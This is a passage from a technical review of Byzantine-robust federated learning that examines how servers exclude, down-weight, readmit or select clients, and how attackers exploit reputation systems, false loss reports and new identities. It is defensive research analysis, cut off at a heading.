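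A filter can also use stored information from absent clients without including it in the average. In *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026), the server stores a short signature of each client's latest update, taken from the layers that rescale signals inside a language model. It compares each new signature with the median of all the stored ones. If the round's clients fall into two groups, it keeps the group closer to this median, even if that group is smaller. In tests with 200 clients, 40% of them training on false target words, models trained with this method predicted text better than models trained with six other defences. The method requires fixed client identities, and the paper does not cover attackers that imitate honest signatures.

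## What happens when honest clients are excluded by mistake?

Excluding clients early keeps attackers from outnumbering honest clients, but a server that acts on little evidence also excludes honest clients. Honest clients with unusual data are most at risk because their updates, like an attacker's, lie far from the majority.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues, in *Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious* (2024), ran an experiment with ten clients training on MNIST. Only one client had images of the digit 0, and two others were attackers that labelled all their images as 9. The server used either Multi-Krum, keeping five updates, or FLAME, a defence that groups updates by cosine similarity and keeps those that agree with the majority. Both methods rejected the attackers and the client with the zeros in every round, and the finished models could not recognise a 0.

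A distance shows that an update is different, but not why. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the clients test each rejected model on labelled images, including a small outside sample of all ten digits, and vote on whether to readmit it. In the best version, the client with the zeros was readmitted to the average 99% of the time, and the attackers never were. Under the variance attack, that client was readmitted 76% of the time and the attackers 8.5% of the time.

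### What the model loses

Suppose the model has one parameter, client $i$'s data favour the value $x_i$, and training settles on the average $\bar{x}$ over $n$ clients. Excluding client $j$ moves the result by

$$\frac{\bar{x}-x_j}{n-1}$$

With IID data, $x_j$ differs from $\bar{x}$ only by sampling error, so the shift is small and has no consistent direction. Losing 10 of 50 honest clients raises the typical error of the average by only about 12%, because $\sqrt{50/40} \approx 1.12$.

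With non-IID data, excluding an honest client can shift the model far and permanently. If a parameter's best value is 1.0 for nine clients and 5.0 for the tenth, the average is 1.4. Excluding the tenth client lowers it to 1.0, and more training does not correct this. If the excluded clients hold all the training images of the digit 0, the model misclassifies every 0, but its overall accuracy on MNIST falls by only about ten percentage points because zeros make up about a tenth of the test images.

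*PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten oilfield sites that jointly train a detector for network attacks, a case in which the rare data are the reason for training together. Joint training raised the share of password attacks detected to 61%, from 38% for a detector trained at one site alone, and the gains were largest for attacks that a site rarely sees. With no attackers present, Multi-Krum accepted the most typical third of sites 93.5% of the time and the least typical third only 40.7%.

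The detector trained with Multi-Krum was still only slightly worse than one trained with plain averaging, scoring 0.690 against 0.706 on a measure that weights all 15 traffic classes equally. The atypical sites still contributed in two rounds out of five. If the server had excluded them after their first rejections, the detector would have been trained without any of their data.

### Twenty rounds with a 5% error rate

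Suppose the filter wrongly flags each honest client with a probability of 5% per round, independently of earlier rounds. If one flag means exclusion, the share of honest clients gone after 20 rounds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

In a federation with 35 honest clients and 15 attackers, about 13 honest clients would remain. If the filter missed all 15 attackers, they would then be the majority.

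An error rate of 5% is plausible early in training. Younesi and colleagues found that the variance of honest updates was 2.3 times higher in early rounds than after training had settled. If the server flags values more than three standard deviations from the average, using the standard deviation from later rounds, it flags about 0.3% of normally distributed honest values late in training but nearly 5% early on.

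Requiring more flags reduces the losses but delays the exclusion of attackers. With full participation, the figures are:

| Flags needed | Honest clients excluded after 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | Average rounds to exclude an attacker flagged 90% of the time | Average rounds if flagged 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 64% | 99% | 1.1 | 2 |
| Two in total | 26% | 96% | 2.2 | 4 |
| Three in total | 8% | 88% | 3.3 | 6 |
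| Two in a row | 4% | 21% | 2.3 | 6 |
| Three in a row | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.7 | 14 |

Excluding clients after a fixed total of flags only delays the mistaken exclusion of honest clients, because they keep collecting flags. The server has to count good rounds in a client's favour. Requiring consecutive flags does this crudely, and the Beta rule in adaptive federated averaging does it more precisely. *FedTrident* keeps a rating that rises after a good verdict and falls after a bad one, and blacklists a client only when its rating reaches the minimum. *DROP* (2025) uses reputation penalties for the same purpose.

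Waiting for three flags in a row instead of one does little harm when the filter is good. It delays the exclusion of an attacker flagged 90% of the time by an average of 2.6 rounds. If attackers are 30% of the clients and training lasts 100 rounds, this reduces the traffic saving by 0.8 percentage points, or by about 4 points if the server selects only a fifth of the clients each round. With a poor filter, the delay mainly harms the model. An attacker flagged half the time gets an average of seven bad updates past the filter before its third flag in a row, compared with one before its first flag.

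### Errors that repeat every round

The figures in the table hold only if errors are independent, which is rarely true with non-IID data. Suppose instead that the filter flags the same 5% of honest clients in every round, those with unusual data, and never flags the others. The average error rate is unchanged, but the server now excludes that 5% whether it waits for one flag or ten.

Reputation scores have the same weakness. In the scheme of Younesi and colleagues, one bad round cancels three good ones, so a client loses reputation on average if the filter flags it in more than a quarter of rounds. Multi-Krum rejected the least typical oilfield sites in 59% of rounds. At that rate, the Beta rule would probably block these honest sites permanently after about 70 rounds. SafeguardSGD's guarantee that it keeps honest clients does not apply here, because it requires IID data.

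### How often filters reject honest clients

Several recent papers report how many honest updates a filter rejects in tests on non-IID data. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* tests a filter that compares each update with the others in its round on direction, size and effect on accuracy, with 10 of 50 clients taking part in each round. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* compares FLAME, FLDetector and other detectors with its own method, SafeFL, which tests the clients' models on synthetic data. In *FedCmp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) group clients by their values on 40 parameters near the model's output and keep the larger group.

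| Filter | Data | Attackers | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-relative screening | MNIST, Dirichlet 0.5 | None | 10.1% |
| Peer-relative screening | MNIST, Dirichlet 0.5 | 20% | 9.7% |
| Peer-relative screening | MNIST, Dirichlet 0.1 | 20% | 23.1% |
| Multi-Krum | Oilfield sites, Dirichlet 0.5 | None | 30.0% |
| FLAME | CIFAR-10, non-IID | None | 43% |
| FLDetector | CIFAR-10, non-IID | None | 35% |
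| SafeFL, clustering version | CIFAR-10, non-IID | None | 0% |
| FedCmp | MNIST, Dirichlet 1 | 5–40% | 0–8.6% |

Peer-relative screening rejected about as many honest updates with attackers as without them, so the errors probably came from differences in the clients' data. Multi-Krum's 30% rejection rate follows from its settings, because the server configured it for three attackers among ten sites. FedCmp also rejects some honest updates when there are no attackers. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 85.7% accuracy without an attack, compared with 86.9% for plain averaging, and its accuracy was slightly higher when attackers were present.

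The SafeFL comparison also includes an adaptive attack, under which the seven rival detectors rejected 13% to 27% of honest clients on CIFAR-10. These figures come from the column labelled false negatives, because the reported accuracies match the error rates only if the labels of the two error columns are swapped. The results also need some caution because one version of SafeFL rejects about half of the clients in every round by design, yet the table reports that it kept 94% of them when there was no attack. SafeFL ignores a flagged client for only one round, partly because removing clients permanently could exclude honest ones.

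A looser filter rejects fewer honest updates but is easier for attackers to evade. Aljumaily and colleagues capped the length of each update at a multiple of a trusted update's length. A multiple of 1.5 rejected 43.5% of honest updates, while 3.5 rejected only 0.9% and treated typical and atypical sites alike. Both settings withstood sign flipping. But when three of the ten sites used an attack designed to stay within the looser filter's limits, the detector's score fell to 0.571. Multi-Krum scored 0.693 against the same number of attackers, but those attackers had not adapted their attack to Multi-Krum.

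Attackers can also cause false rejections. In one version of the oilfield system, the server compared each update with the previous round's average. Attackers gradually shifted this average in their favour until the server was rejecting 85% of honest updates with two attackers and 97% with three. Causing false rejections is even simpler when attackers are in the majority. When 65% of clients were attackers, FedCmp rejected nearly every honest update because it kept the larger group. If a single rejection is enough to expel a client, one round in which attackers happen to outnumber honest clients could expel all the honest clients in it.

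### Misjudging the number of attackers

Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean require the server to estimate how many clients are Byzantine. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyzes what happens when the estimate $\hat f$ differs from the true number $f$.

If the server underestimates the number of attackers, the error may have no limit. Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, two attackers send −32, and the server uses the trimmed mean with $\hat f=1$. It drops 1.1 and one −32, and the average of the rest is about −10. The attackers can make the error as large as they like by sending numbers further from zero. Chen and colleagues prove that training can diverge in such cases, even on problems that are otherwise easy to solve.

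If the estimate is too high, the error is limited but grows with $\hat f$. Chen and colleagues measure it as Bareilles and colleagues do, by the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the honest updates. For any rule that tolerates $\hat f \ge f$ Byzantine clients, the worst case of this ratio is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

For example, 16 honest clients take part, and the server allows for four attackers. Twelve clients send 0 and four send 1. The server cannot distinguish this from a case where the four are attackers and all the honest updates are 0, so the rule has to return 0. But all 16 are honest, so the correct average is 0.25. The squared error is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.1875, so their ratio is 1/3, which equals $4/(16-0-4)$. Any rule that protects the model from four attackers must therefore be able to ignore four honest clients with unusual data.

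Chen and colleagues also prove that some rule comes within a constant factor of this bound, and that the remaining error in training is of order $\hat f G^2/(n-f-\hat f)$, where $G^2$ limits how much the clients' gradients differ. With identical data $G$ is zero, and overestimating costs nothing in the long run. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and the trimmed mean. Attackers sent random numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent for heavily skewed data (Dirichlet parameter 0.1) and nearly IID data (10):

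| Estimate $\hat f$ | No attackers, skewed | No attackers, nearly IID | Four attackers, skewed | Four attackers, nearly IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With four attackers, underestimating their number by one ruined the model. Overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on skewed data and by 2 points on nearly IID data. A server that is unsure of the number should therefore guess high, although this lowers accuracy substantially when the data is skewed.

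If a server has excluded all four attackers, it can lower $\hat f$, its estimate of the number of attackers among the remaining clients, to zero and use every remaining update in full. But if the four clients it excluded were honest, lowering $\hat f$ to zero leaves the model with no protection against the attackers that remain.

### MUD-HoG: separating attackers from unreliable clients

Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, distinguish attackers from unreliable clients, which are honest but have some poor data. For example, a cheap camera may take blurred pictures of things no other client has photographed. Their method, MUD-HoG, gives unreliable clients less weight and leaves attackers out of the average.

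For each client, the server keeps a short history, which is the average of its last three gradients, and a long history, which is the sum of all of them. Each round, it sorts the clients as follows:

1. It computes the median of the short histories. A client whose short history points away from this median counts as a sign flipper.
2. It clusters the remaining short histories. The smaller group should contain clients that add noise and clients with poor data. The server splits this group at the largest gap in distance from the median of the larger group and treats the more distant clients as attackers.
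3. It divides the remaining clients into two clusters by their long histories and treats the smaller one as label flippers. A label flipper pushes the model towards the same wrong answer every round, so its effect builds up in the sum.
4. Among the clients still left, it looks for the largest gap in direction from the median. Clients beyond the gap count as unreliable, and their updates get half the normal weight.

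The server confirms that a client is an attacker only after detecting it in two consecutive rounds, so the earliest it can do this is round 4. It needs to store only four vectors per client, no matter how long training lasts.

Gupta and colleagues tested MUD-HoG on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 40 clients, mildly non-IID data and 40 rounds. With 27.5% attackers, it identified sign flippers and noise attackers in round 4, label flippers between rounds 4 and 6, and unreliable clients in round 5 or 6. As the share of attackers rose from 12.5% to 47.5%, its accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on MNIST and by at most 1.5 points on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy with the geometric median fell by 9 to 13 points. The best competing method was at most 1.5 points behind MUD-HoG.

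The tests provide little evidence about false exclusion. The reported detection ratio counts only attackers and unreliable clients that the server found, so wrongly flagging normal clients would not lower it. Step 3 always produces a smaller cluster, even if no client has flipped labels. Every experiment included at least three label flippers, so none tested this case. Gupta and colleagues also did not compare halving an unreliable client's weight with excluding it, which would have shown how useful its data were.

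### Lower weight or exclusion

If the server mistakes an honest client for an attacker, down-weighting the client does less harm than excluding it. In the example where nine clients favour 1.0 and one favours 5.0, halving the unusual client's weight gives 1.21, about halfway between the correct 1.4 and the 1.0 that exclusion would give. The client also keeps sending updates, so the server can correct its mistake, as it does in the loss-based method of Bhaskar and colleagues.

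The peer-relative screening experiments compare trust weighting with screening on the same clients, data and schedule. With heavily skewed data and 20% of clients flipping labels, trust weighting reached 96.4% accuracy even though it accepted every malicious update. Screening rejected 88.6% of the malicious updates but reached only 95.3% accuracy, probably because it also rejected 23% of the honest ones. With milder skew, both reached 98.4%. The screened version also used a trimmed mean, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of screening.

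Low weights worked well because label flippers send updates of roughly normal size. In the screened version with milder skew, trust ended at about 0.48 for honest clients and 0.03 for attackers. With those weights, two attackers among ten clients would have 1.5% of the influence. An attacker that writes its own update can offset a low weight by sending larger numbers. If two clients send 0.9 and 1.1 with full weight and an attacker sends −32 with a weight of 0.1, the weighted average is −0.57, which has the wrong sign. The server therefore also has to limit the size of updates.

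The main objection to down-weighting is that the client still takes up a place in the round, though its update hardly counts. A server that only lowers weights therefore gets none of the savings of exclusion.

Temporarily excluding a client frees its place for another and still lets it return later, but repeated errors can keep it out for a long time. Under MONZA's doubling quarantine, an honest client that is wrongly flagged in 5% of the rounds it participates in gets about five flags per 100 such rounds. For five flags, it must sit out a total of 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 rounds.

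*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) makes the penalty depend on the kind of evidence. In this system for hospitals that train without a central server, clients check one another's updates and publish the figures behind each vote. The system temporarily suspends a client that merely looks unusual. It permanently removes a client only on proof of misconduct that an honest client could not produce, such as a published vote that does not match the client's own figures.

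## Can an attacker earn or regain a place among the selected clients?

Any rule that lets an honest client back in after a mistaken exclusion can let an attacker back in too. An attacker may not need readmission if it behaves well until the server trusts it. Some selection rules also depend on figures that clients report about themselves, which an attacker can falsify.

### Behaving well before attacking

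Suppose a client earns 50 good verdicts and then sends only bad updates, and the filter catches every one. MAB-RFL selects clients according to their share of good verdicts, so this client's chance of selection is 98% when the attack starts and still 82% after ten bad verdicts. Adaptive federated averaging permanently blocks a new client after six bad verdicts, but it would need about 70 to block this one.

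The attacker gains more if a good record also gives its updates more weight. In FLARE, the reputation system of Younesi and colleagues, ten good rounds raise a client's reputation from 0.5 to the maximum of 1, which doubles its weight in the average. With the threshold at its starting value, the server then excludes the client after six suspicious rounds, compared with two for a newcomer.

FLARE penalizes a suspicious round more than it rewards a good one, to make trust harder to gain than to lose. But a client that attacks every fifth time it takes part still gains 0.05 in trust per cycle, even if it is caught every time. When FLARE flags possible alternation of this kind, it gives more weight to its score for regular participation and response times. That would not help against an attacker that always replies on time.

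Bouchiha and Blanc also make trust easier to lose than to gain. Their server combines a client's old reputation with its score on the latest training task, and gives the old reputation less weight if the new score is below the average reputation. For example, if that weight is normally 0.8 but drops to 0.4 after a below-average score, a client that scores 0.1 after a reputation of 0.9 falls to 0.42, while one that scores 0.9 after a reputation of 0.1 rises only to 0.26.

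In tests of backdoor attacks that began in round 0, 30 or 60, Multi-Krum and two related filters caught 98 to 99% of the malicious updates regardless of when the attack began. Multi-Krum compares updates within one round, so a client's earlier good behaviour doesn't make its later updates more likely to be accepted. Delaying an attack helps the attacker only if the server takes the client's past behaviour into account.

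SafeguardSGD uses such a record, removing clients whose summed gradients drift too far from the others'. The permitted distance grows with every round in the window, including those in which an attacker behaves honestly. In the simplified test with a limit of $3\sigma\sqrt{t}$, an attacker that shifts its updates by $0.3\sigma$ from the start reaches the limit after 100 rounds. If it first behaves honestly for 250 rounds, it can attack for about 216 rounds before reaching it. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tried a similar delay, and the server still detected the attack quickly because the attacker's distance began to grow much faster than an honest client's.

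### FPD: judging recent conduct separately

Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, propose a selection rule aimed at attackers that behave well first. Several of them also designed MAB-RFL. Their defence, FPD, keeps two records for each client $k$. One covers all its verdicts, with $B_k^O$ good and $M_k^O$ bad. The other covers only the last ten rounds in which the server selected that client, with $B_k^R$ good and $M_k^R$ bad. Before each round, the server draws the client's probability of selection from

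$$p_k \sim \begin{cases}\text{Beta}(1+B_k^O,\;1+M_k^O) & \text{if } \dfrac{B_k^O}{B_k^O+M_k^O} < \dfrac{B_k^R}{B_k^R+M_k^R}\\[2ex] \text{Beta}(1+B_k^R,\;1+M_k^R) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The server thus uses whichever record has the smaller share of good verdicts. Averaged over the draws, the chance of selection is $(1+B)/(2+B+M)$ for that record. For the client with 50 good verdicts, it changes as follows once the attack starts:

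| Bad verdicts since the attack began | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection, MAB-RFL | 98% | 96% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 71% |
| Chance of selection, FPD | 92% | 83% | 67% | 50% | 8% | 8% |

Ten bad verdicts are enough to cancel a good record of any length, but a bad record takes longer to overcome. A client with 40 bad verdicts followed by ten good ones has a 21% chance of being selected under both methods, because FPD uses the overall record in that case.

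FPD is less strict than MAB-RFL with a client that has attacked from the start. Both of that client's records contain only bad verdicts, so the server uses the more recent record, and the client's chance of selection never falls below one in twelve.

In the first ten rounds, the server selects every client because it has too little information to choose well. With perfect verdicts, a constant attacker would therefore take part in about 17 or 18 of 100 rounds, compared with 12 or 13 under MAB-RFL. An attacker can also easily build a good record in the opening rounds. If it sends ten honest updates, it has a 92% chance of selection in round 11, the same as an honest client.

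In FPD, however, a good record only gets a client into the round, and the server still filters every update. As in MAB-RFL, the server rejects updates that are too similar to each other (in FPD, those with a cosine similarity above 0.8) and then looks for outliers. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce past good updates, corrects those that appear slightly distorted.

### What the selection step contributes

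Wan and colleagues tested FPD with 50 clients for 100 rounds on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data and 30% attackers, FPD was the only defence that withstood the variance attack. The other defences included FLTrust, which compares clients' updates with one that the server computes from its own clean data. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 75.5% accuracy.

| Attackers | Krum (%) | Median (%) | FLTrust (%) | FPD (%) |
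|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.1 | 67.8 | 72.0 | 74.8 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 59.7 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| 30% | 10.0 | 50.5 | 56.2 | 73.4 |
| 40% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 48.7 | 72.5 |
| 48% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.4 | 71.6 |

They also removed one part of FPD at a time, testing on CIFAR-10 with 30% attackers. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost with each removal. In the coordinated reversal attack, attackers jointly send updates that point away from the honest direction.

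| Part removed | Variance attack | Coordinated reversal | Label flipping | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by record | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Similarity filter | 4.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Outlier filter | 1.1 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Correction of distorted updates | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

This is one of the few tests that isolate the effect of selecting clients by their record while a real filter is in use. The gain is modest, and smaller than the 5% gain from selecting only honest clients in the earlier MAB-RFL experiment, which also had 15 attackers among 50 clients. Some of it may come from the first ten rounds, in which every client took part. Wan and colleagues do not say how the server chose clients after they removed the selection step.

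None of the tests includes attackers that behave well first, so the advantage of the separate recent record remains a calculation.

### Returning under a new identity

A record is useful only if the server can attach it to the right client. Suppose four of ten clients shift their updates by $0.3\sigma$ each round. If identities stay fixed, only those four clients' sums drift. If all ten clients swap identities at random every round, each identity's sum drifts by $0.12\sigma$ per round on average, so no sum stands out from the others.

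The same is true of verdict counts and reputations. Single-round rules such as Krum are unaffected by such swaps, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that a robust defence may still need fixed identities, because the variance attack defeats rules without memory.

An attacker need not swap identities with anyone if it can register again. This pays off whenever the server treats strangers better than known offenders, as all of these methods do:

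| Method | Attacker after ten bad verdicts | The same attacker under a new identity |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive federated averaging | Blocked after six | Takes part until it has six more |
| MAB-RFL | 8% chance of selection | 50% |
| FPD, after the opening rounds | 8% chance of selection | 50% |
| FLARE | Reputation 0 | Reputation 0.5 |
| FPP | Reputation 0.20 | Reputation 1 |

The row for FPP, the rollback system of Assumpcao and Villas, assumes ten bad rounds with no good ones in between. FPP favors newcomers the most because every client starts with the maximum reputation. Younesi and colleagues rule out attackers rejoining as newcomers by assuming that clients cannot forge identities.

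If registration is free and immediate, even a permanent block doesn't stop an attacker, who can send six bad updates, get blocked, register again and continue. Making every new identity wait 24 rounds limits the attacker to six rounds out of every 30, while an honest newcomer waits only once.

A server could also ask for a deposit, an option in Bouchiha and Blanc's system for paid participants. Neither measure suits a federation of phones that each take part once, because nearly every client is then a newcomer.

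### Readmitting everyone at regular intervals

SafeguardSGD can tolerate some identity changes if the server puts every client back on the list at the end of each long window. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds, because the proof requires fixed identities only within a window. They reset the list every 3,000 rounds, or six passes through the data. A simpler version has a single window of 1,500 rounds.

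Honest and malicious clients can then exchange identities every six passes. Without a reset, an exchange would give the attacker an accepted identity and leave the honest client with an excluded one.

The reset also lets clients with temporary faults return. Suppose a client sends faulty gradients for the first ten passes and then works correctly. The server removes it, readmits it after pass 6, removes it again and readmits it after pass 12. The model trains without the client's data for two passes after the repair, whereas permanent removal would exclude that data for the remaining 130 of the 140 passes.

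Resets also let attackers return. If catching them takes 150 rounds after each reset, the most it took under the variance attack, they are present for 5% of the rounds with a 3,000-round window and 10% with a 1,500-round window. With 40% attackers, exclusion then saves 38% of the traffic with the longer window and 36% with the shorter one, compared with almost 40% for permanent removal. In a test with regular resets, SafeguardSGD still performed well under the variance attack. In a short training run with a reset every 300 rounds and the same detection time, attackers would be present half the time and the saving would fall to 20%.

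Attackers can still change identities more often than the server resets its list. A reset also gives every attacker a new allowance for small shifts.

### Selecting the clients with the highest loss

A client on whose data the shared model performs badly probably has something to teach it. Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, use this idea in a rule called Power-of-Choice:

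1. The server draws a group of candidates at random, favouring those with more data.
2. Each candidate measures the loss of the current model on its own data and reports it.
3. The server selects the candidates with the highest reported losses for training.

Training was up to three times as fast as with random selection, and test accuracy was up to 10% higher. Cho and colleagues also prove that favouring high losses can leave a permanent error. For smooth, strongly convex losses, this part of their bound is

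$$\frac{8L\Gamma}{3\mu}\left(\frac{\tilde\rho}{\bar\rho}-1\right)$$

Here $L$ and $\mu$ are the largest and smallest curvature of the loss, and $\Gamma$ measures how much the clients' best models disagree. The ratio $\rho$ compares the selected clients' distance from their own best loss with the average distance over all clients. $\bar\rho$ is its smallest value over all models, and $\tilde\rho$ is its largest value at the overall best model. Under random selection the ratio is always 1, so the term is zero. A higher $\bar\rho$ means faster training.

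Favouring clients with high loss works against robustness because wrong labels also produce a high loss. A hospital with rare cases and a client with flipped labels may both report a loss of 3 when the average is 0.5. Cho and colleagues note that earlier work on training with a single dataset did the opposite, favouring examples with low loss to limit the influence of outliers.

An attacker can also lie about its loss. Suppose the server draws 20 equally likely candidates from 50 clients, 15 of them attackers, and selects the ten that report the highest loss. If every attacker reports an enormous loss, the server selects the attackers among the candidates first. By the hypergeometric formula, attackers then make up a majority of the selected clients in 62% of rounds, compared with 3% under random selection.

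In Assumpcao and Villas's tests with 12 clients, a single attacker sending random noise completely disrupted training under Power-of-Choice. FPP also selects clients by reported loss, but its rollback kept the same attack from ruining the model. In a test with no attackers and 345 clients, seven of them training per round, both methods learned faster than plain averaging with random selection.

### Limiting the effect of a false report

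*Oort* (2020) describes a selection system for large federations that combines a client's loss with its speed. A client with examples $B_i$ gets the score

$$|B_i|\sqrt{\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{k\in B_i}\text{Loss}(k)^2}$$

and the server lowers the score if the client takes longer than the preferred round time. The system reached its target accuracy 1.2 to 14.1 times as fast as random selection.

The paper proposes several safeguards against clients that deliberately report a very high loss. The server caps scores, for instance at the 95th percentile, and draws at random from the high scorers instead of always taking the top ones. It also stops favouring a client after selecting it more than ten times.

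The cap works only while few clients lie. If 30% of clients report enormous losses, the 95th percentile is itself a false report. The limit on selections is more dependable, but it also excludes honest clients that are still useful. If each client can be selected ten times, 14,477 clients filling 100 places per round, as in one of the experiments, would last for more than 1,400 rounds, while 50 clients filling ten places per round would run out after 50 rounds.

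An attacker can get around the limit by taking a new identity, because the server always reserves at least a fifth of the places for clients it has never selected. Among these, it prefers clients that seem fast, and it may infer their speed from the device model.

In tests with flipped labels, *Oort* outperformed random selection at every level of corruption. It also remained faster than random selection when the experimenters added heavy random noise to the scores. Neither test covers deliberately false reports, which all favour the attacker.

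### What a server can check for itself

Németh and colleagues report that most selection methods start with a value the server requests from each client, and they warn that malicious clients may change their behaviour or data to look more attractive. The server cannot verify a client's loss on private data or its number of training examples. Plain averaging weights clients by their number of examples, so if nine honest clients have 100 each and an attacker claims 900, the attacker gets half the total weight. The server can avoid this by giving every client equal weight or capping the number it accepts.

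The server can count how often it has selected a client and measure how long each reply takes. A client can delay its reply to look slower, but it can look faster only by replying sooner.

A server with trusted data can also test the model that a client returns, as in FedGreed (Kritharakis et al.), which prefers models with a low loss on that data. Power-of-Choice selects clients before training and favours those on whose data the shared model has a high loss. A server could use both methods, selecting clients by the loss they report and then accepting or rejecting their returned models by the loss it measures itself.

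A false report would then usually do no more harm than take up a place in the round. But FedGreed needs at least one honest client per round, and in the example with 20 candidates, lying attackers would take all ten places in 1.4% of rounds. Filling some of the places at random would make this much rarer.

Assumpcao and Villas designed FPP to work with secure aggregation and without trusted data, so the server relies on the losses that nine clients report. Suppose the last approved loss was 1.0 and the new model is equally good. If eight clients report 1.0 and an attacker reports more than 3.25, the average of the nine reports exceeds the limit of 1.25. The server then discards a good model and lowers the reputation of the clients that trained it, whether or not the attacker was among them. If the attacker reports zero instead, it can hide an increase of up to 41% in the true loss. One client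 would find it much harder to distort the median of the nine reports.

Cryptographic proofs can verify some of a client's work without revealing its data. Bouchiha and Blanc cite VerifBFL, a system in which clients prove the accuracy of their trained models. They note that it remains vulnerable to a client that plants a backdoor in its own data, because the proof does not show that the data are free of tampering.

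## Do the gains carry over to deployed systems?

Most experiments on exclusion simulate a few dozen clients that take part repeatedly. Some deployed systems resemble this, but others are very different. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cross-silo learning, in which a group of organisations all join every round, from cross-device learning, in which the server selects a tiny fraction of the available phones or other small devices.

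### How often the server sees each client

Adaptive federated averaging blocks a client after judging six of its updates bad. If every organisation takes part in every round, the server has six verdicts on each after six rounds. If the server picks ten of 50 clients each round, each client takes part in about one round in five, so six verdicts take about 30 rounds. If it picks 1,000 of a million phones, each phone takes part about once in 1,000 rounds, so six verdicts take 6,000 rounds on average, twice as many as Google needed to train its keyboard model.

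After 1,000 rounds in this phone system, 37% of the phones have never taken part and another 37% have taken part once. Only 0.06% have taken part six times or more. Blocking attacked phones after six bad verdicts would free about 0.01% of the places they take up. Even blocking them after one bad verdict would free only 37%, because the other 63% go to phones taking part for the first time.

Methods that compare a client's update with its past updates have the same problem. FLDetector predicts a client's update from the one it sent in the previous round, but on average only one of the 1,000 phones in a round also took part in the round before. Khan and colleagues conclude that FLDetector and FedRecover are incompatible with cross-device learning. They did not test this, but the low overlap between rounds supports their conclusion.

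When the clients are organisations, a record of their past updates can help even without an algorithm that uses it. An operator that sees bad updates from one of 20 hospitals can call that hospital and ask it to fix its software.

### How many phones can an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that research on attacks assumes far too many attackers. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion at their estimate of $25 per device. They consider a share of up to 0.1% realistic for data poisoning, and up to 0.01% for update poisoning, where the attacker must break into the phone's software. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, at a cost of $2.5 million.

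These percentages come from surveys and expert discussions at a Google workshop, and two of the four authors work at Google. The percentages also rest on the assumption that the provider already stops attackers from registering fake clients in bulk. Otherwise, the cost of a phone no longer limits the attacker.

The estimates cover only deliberate attacks, but a bug in one software version could make far more than 0.1% of phones send bad updates at once.

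Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares on CIFAR-10, on FEMNIST and on Purchase, a set of shopping records with 100 classes. Khan and colleagues later ran a larger test on text from the Stack Overflow website, with each user as a client. Multiplying the rounds by the share of clients selected gives the number of times each client takes part:

| System | Clients | Selected per round | Rounds | Times each client takes part |
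|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small simulation | 50 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 2.5 |
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 0.7 |
| Stack Overflow | 342,477 | 50 | 1,500 | 0.2 |
| Phone system | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The CIFAR-10 test would provide enough evidence for a record even though only 2.5% of its clients take part in each round, but the FEMNIST and Stack Overflow tests would not.

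### Plain averaging with very few attackers

With plain averaging and no defence, Shejwalkar and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack (%) | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients (%) | Update poisoning, 0.01% of clients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Elsewhere the paper gives different losses for FEMNIST, about five points for data poisoning and two for update poisoning. The smallest share of malicious clients is also hard to simulate, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. The CIFAR-10 test presumably set how often an attacker appears instead of assigning the attacker a fixed set of clients.

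Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, contrary to the usual claim that one attacker can wreck it. Their conclusion depends heavily on how they measure accuracy, which is by the highest value the model reaches in any round. On FEMNIST, an attacker with 0.01% of the clients gets one of the 50 places in a training round about once in 200 rounds. It then sends an update so large that the model learns nothing more, but the accuracy reached before that round still counts. An operator would get the same result only by saving earlier versions of the model and returning to the best one.

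A larger round makes this attack stronger, as they also found. With 1,000 clients per round, an attacker who controls 0.01% of all clients would take part in about one round in ten, and training with plain averaging would make almost no progress.

### Norm-bounding

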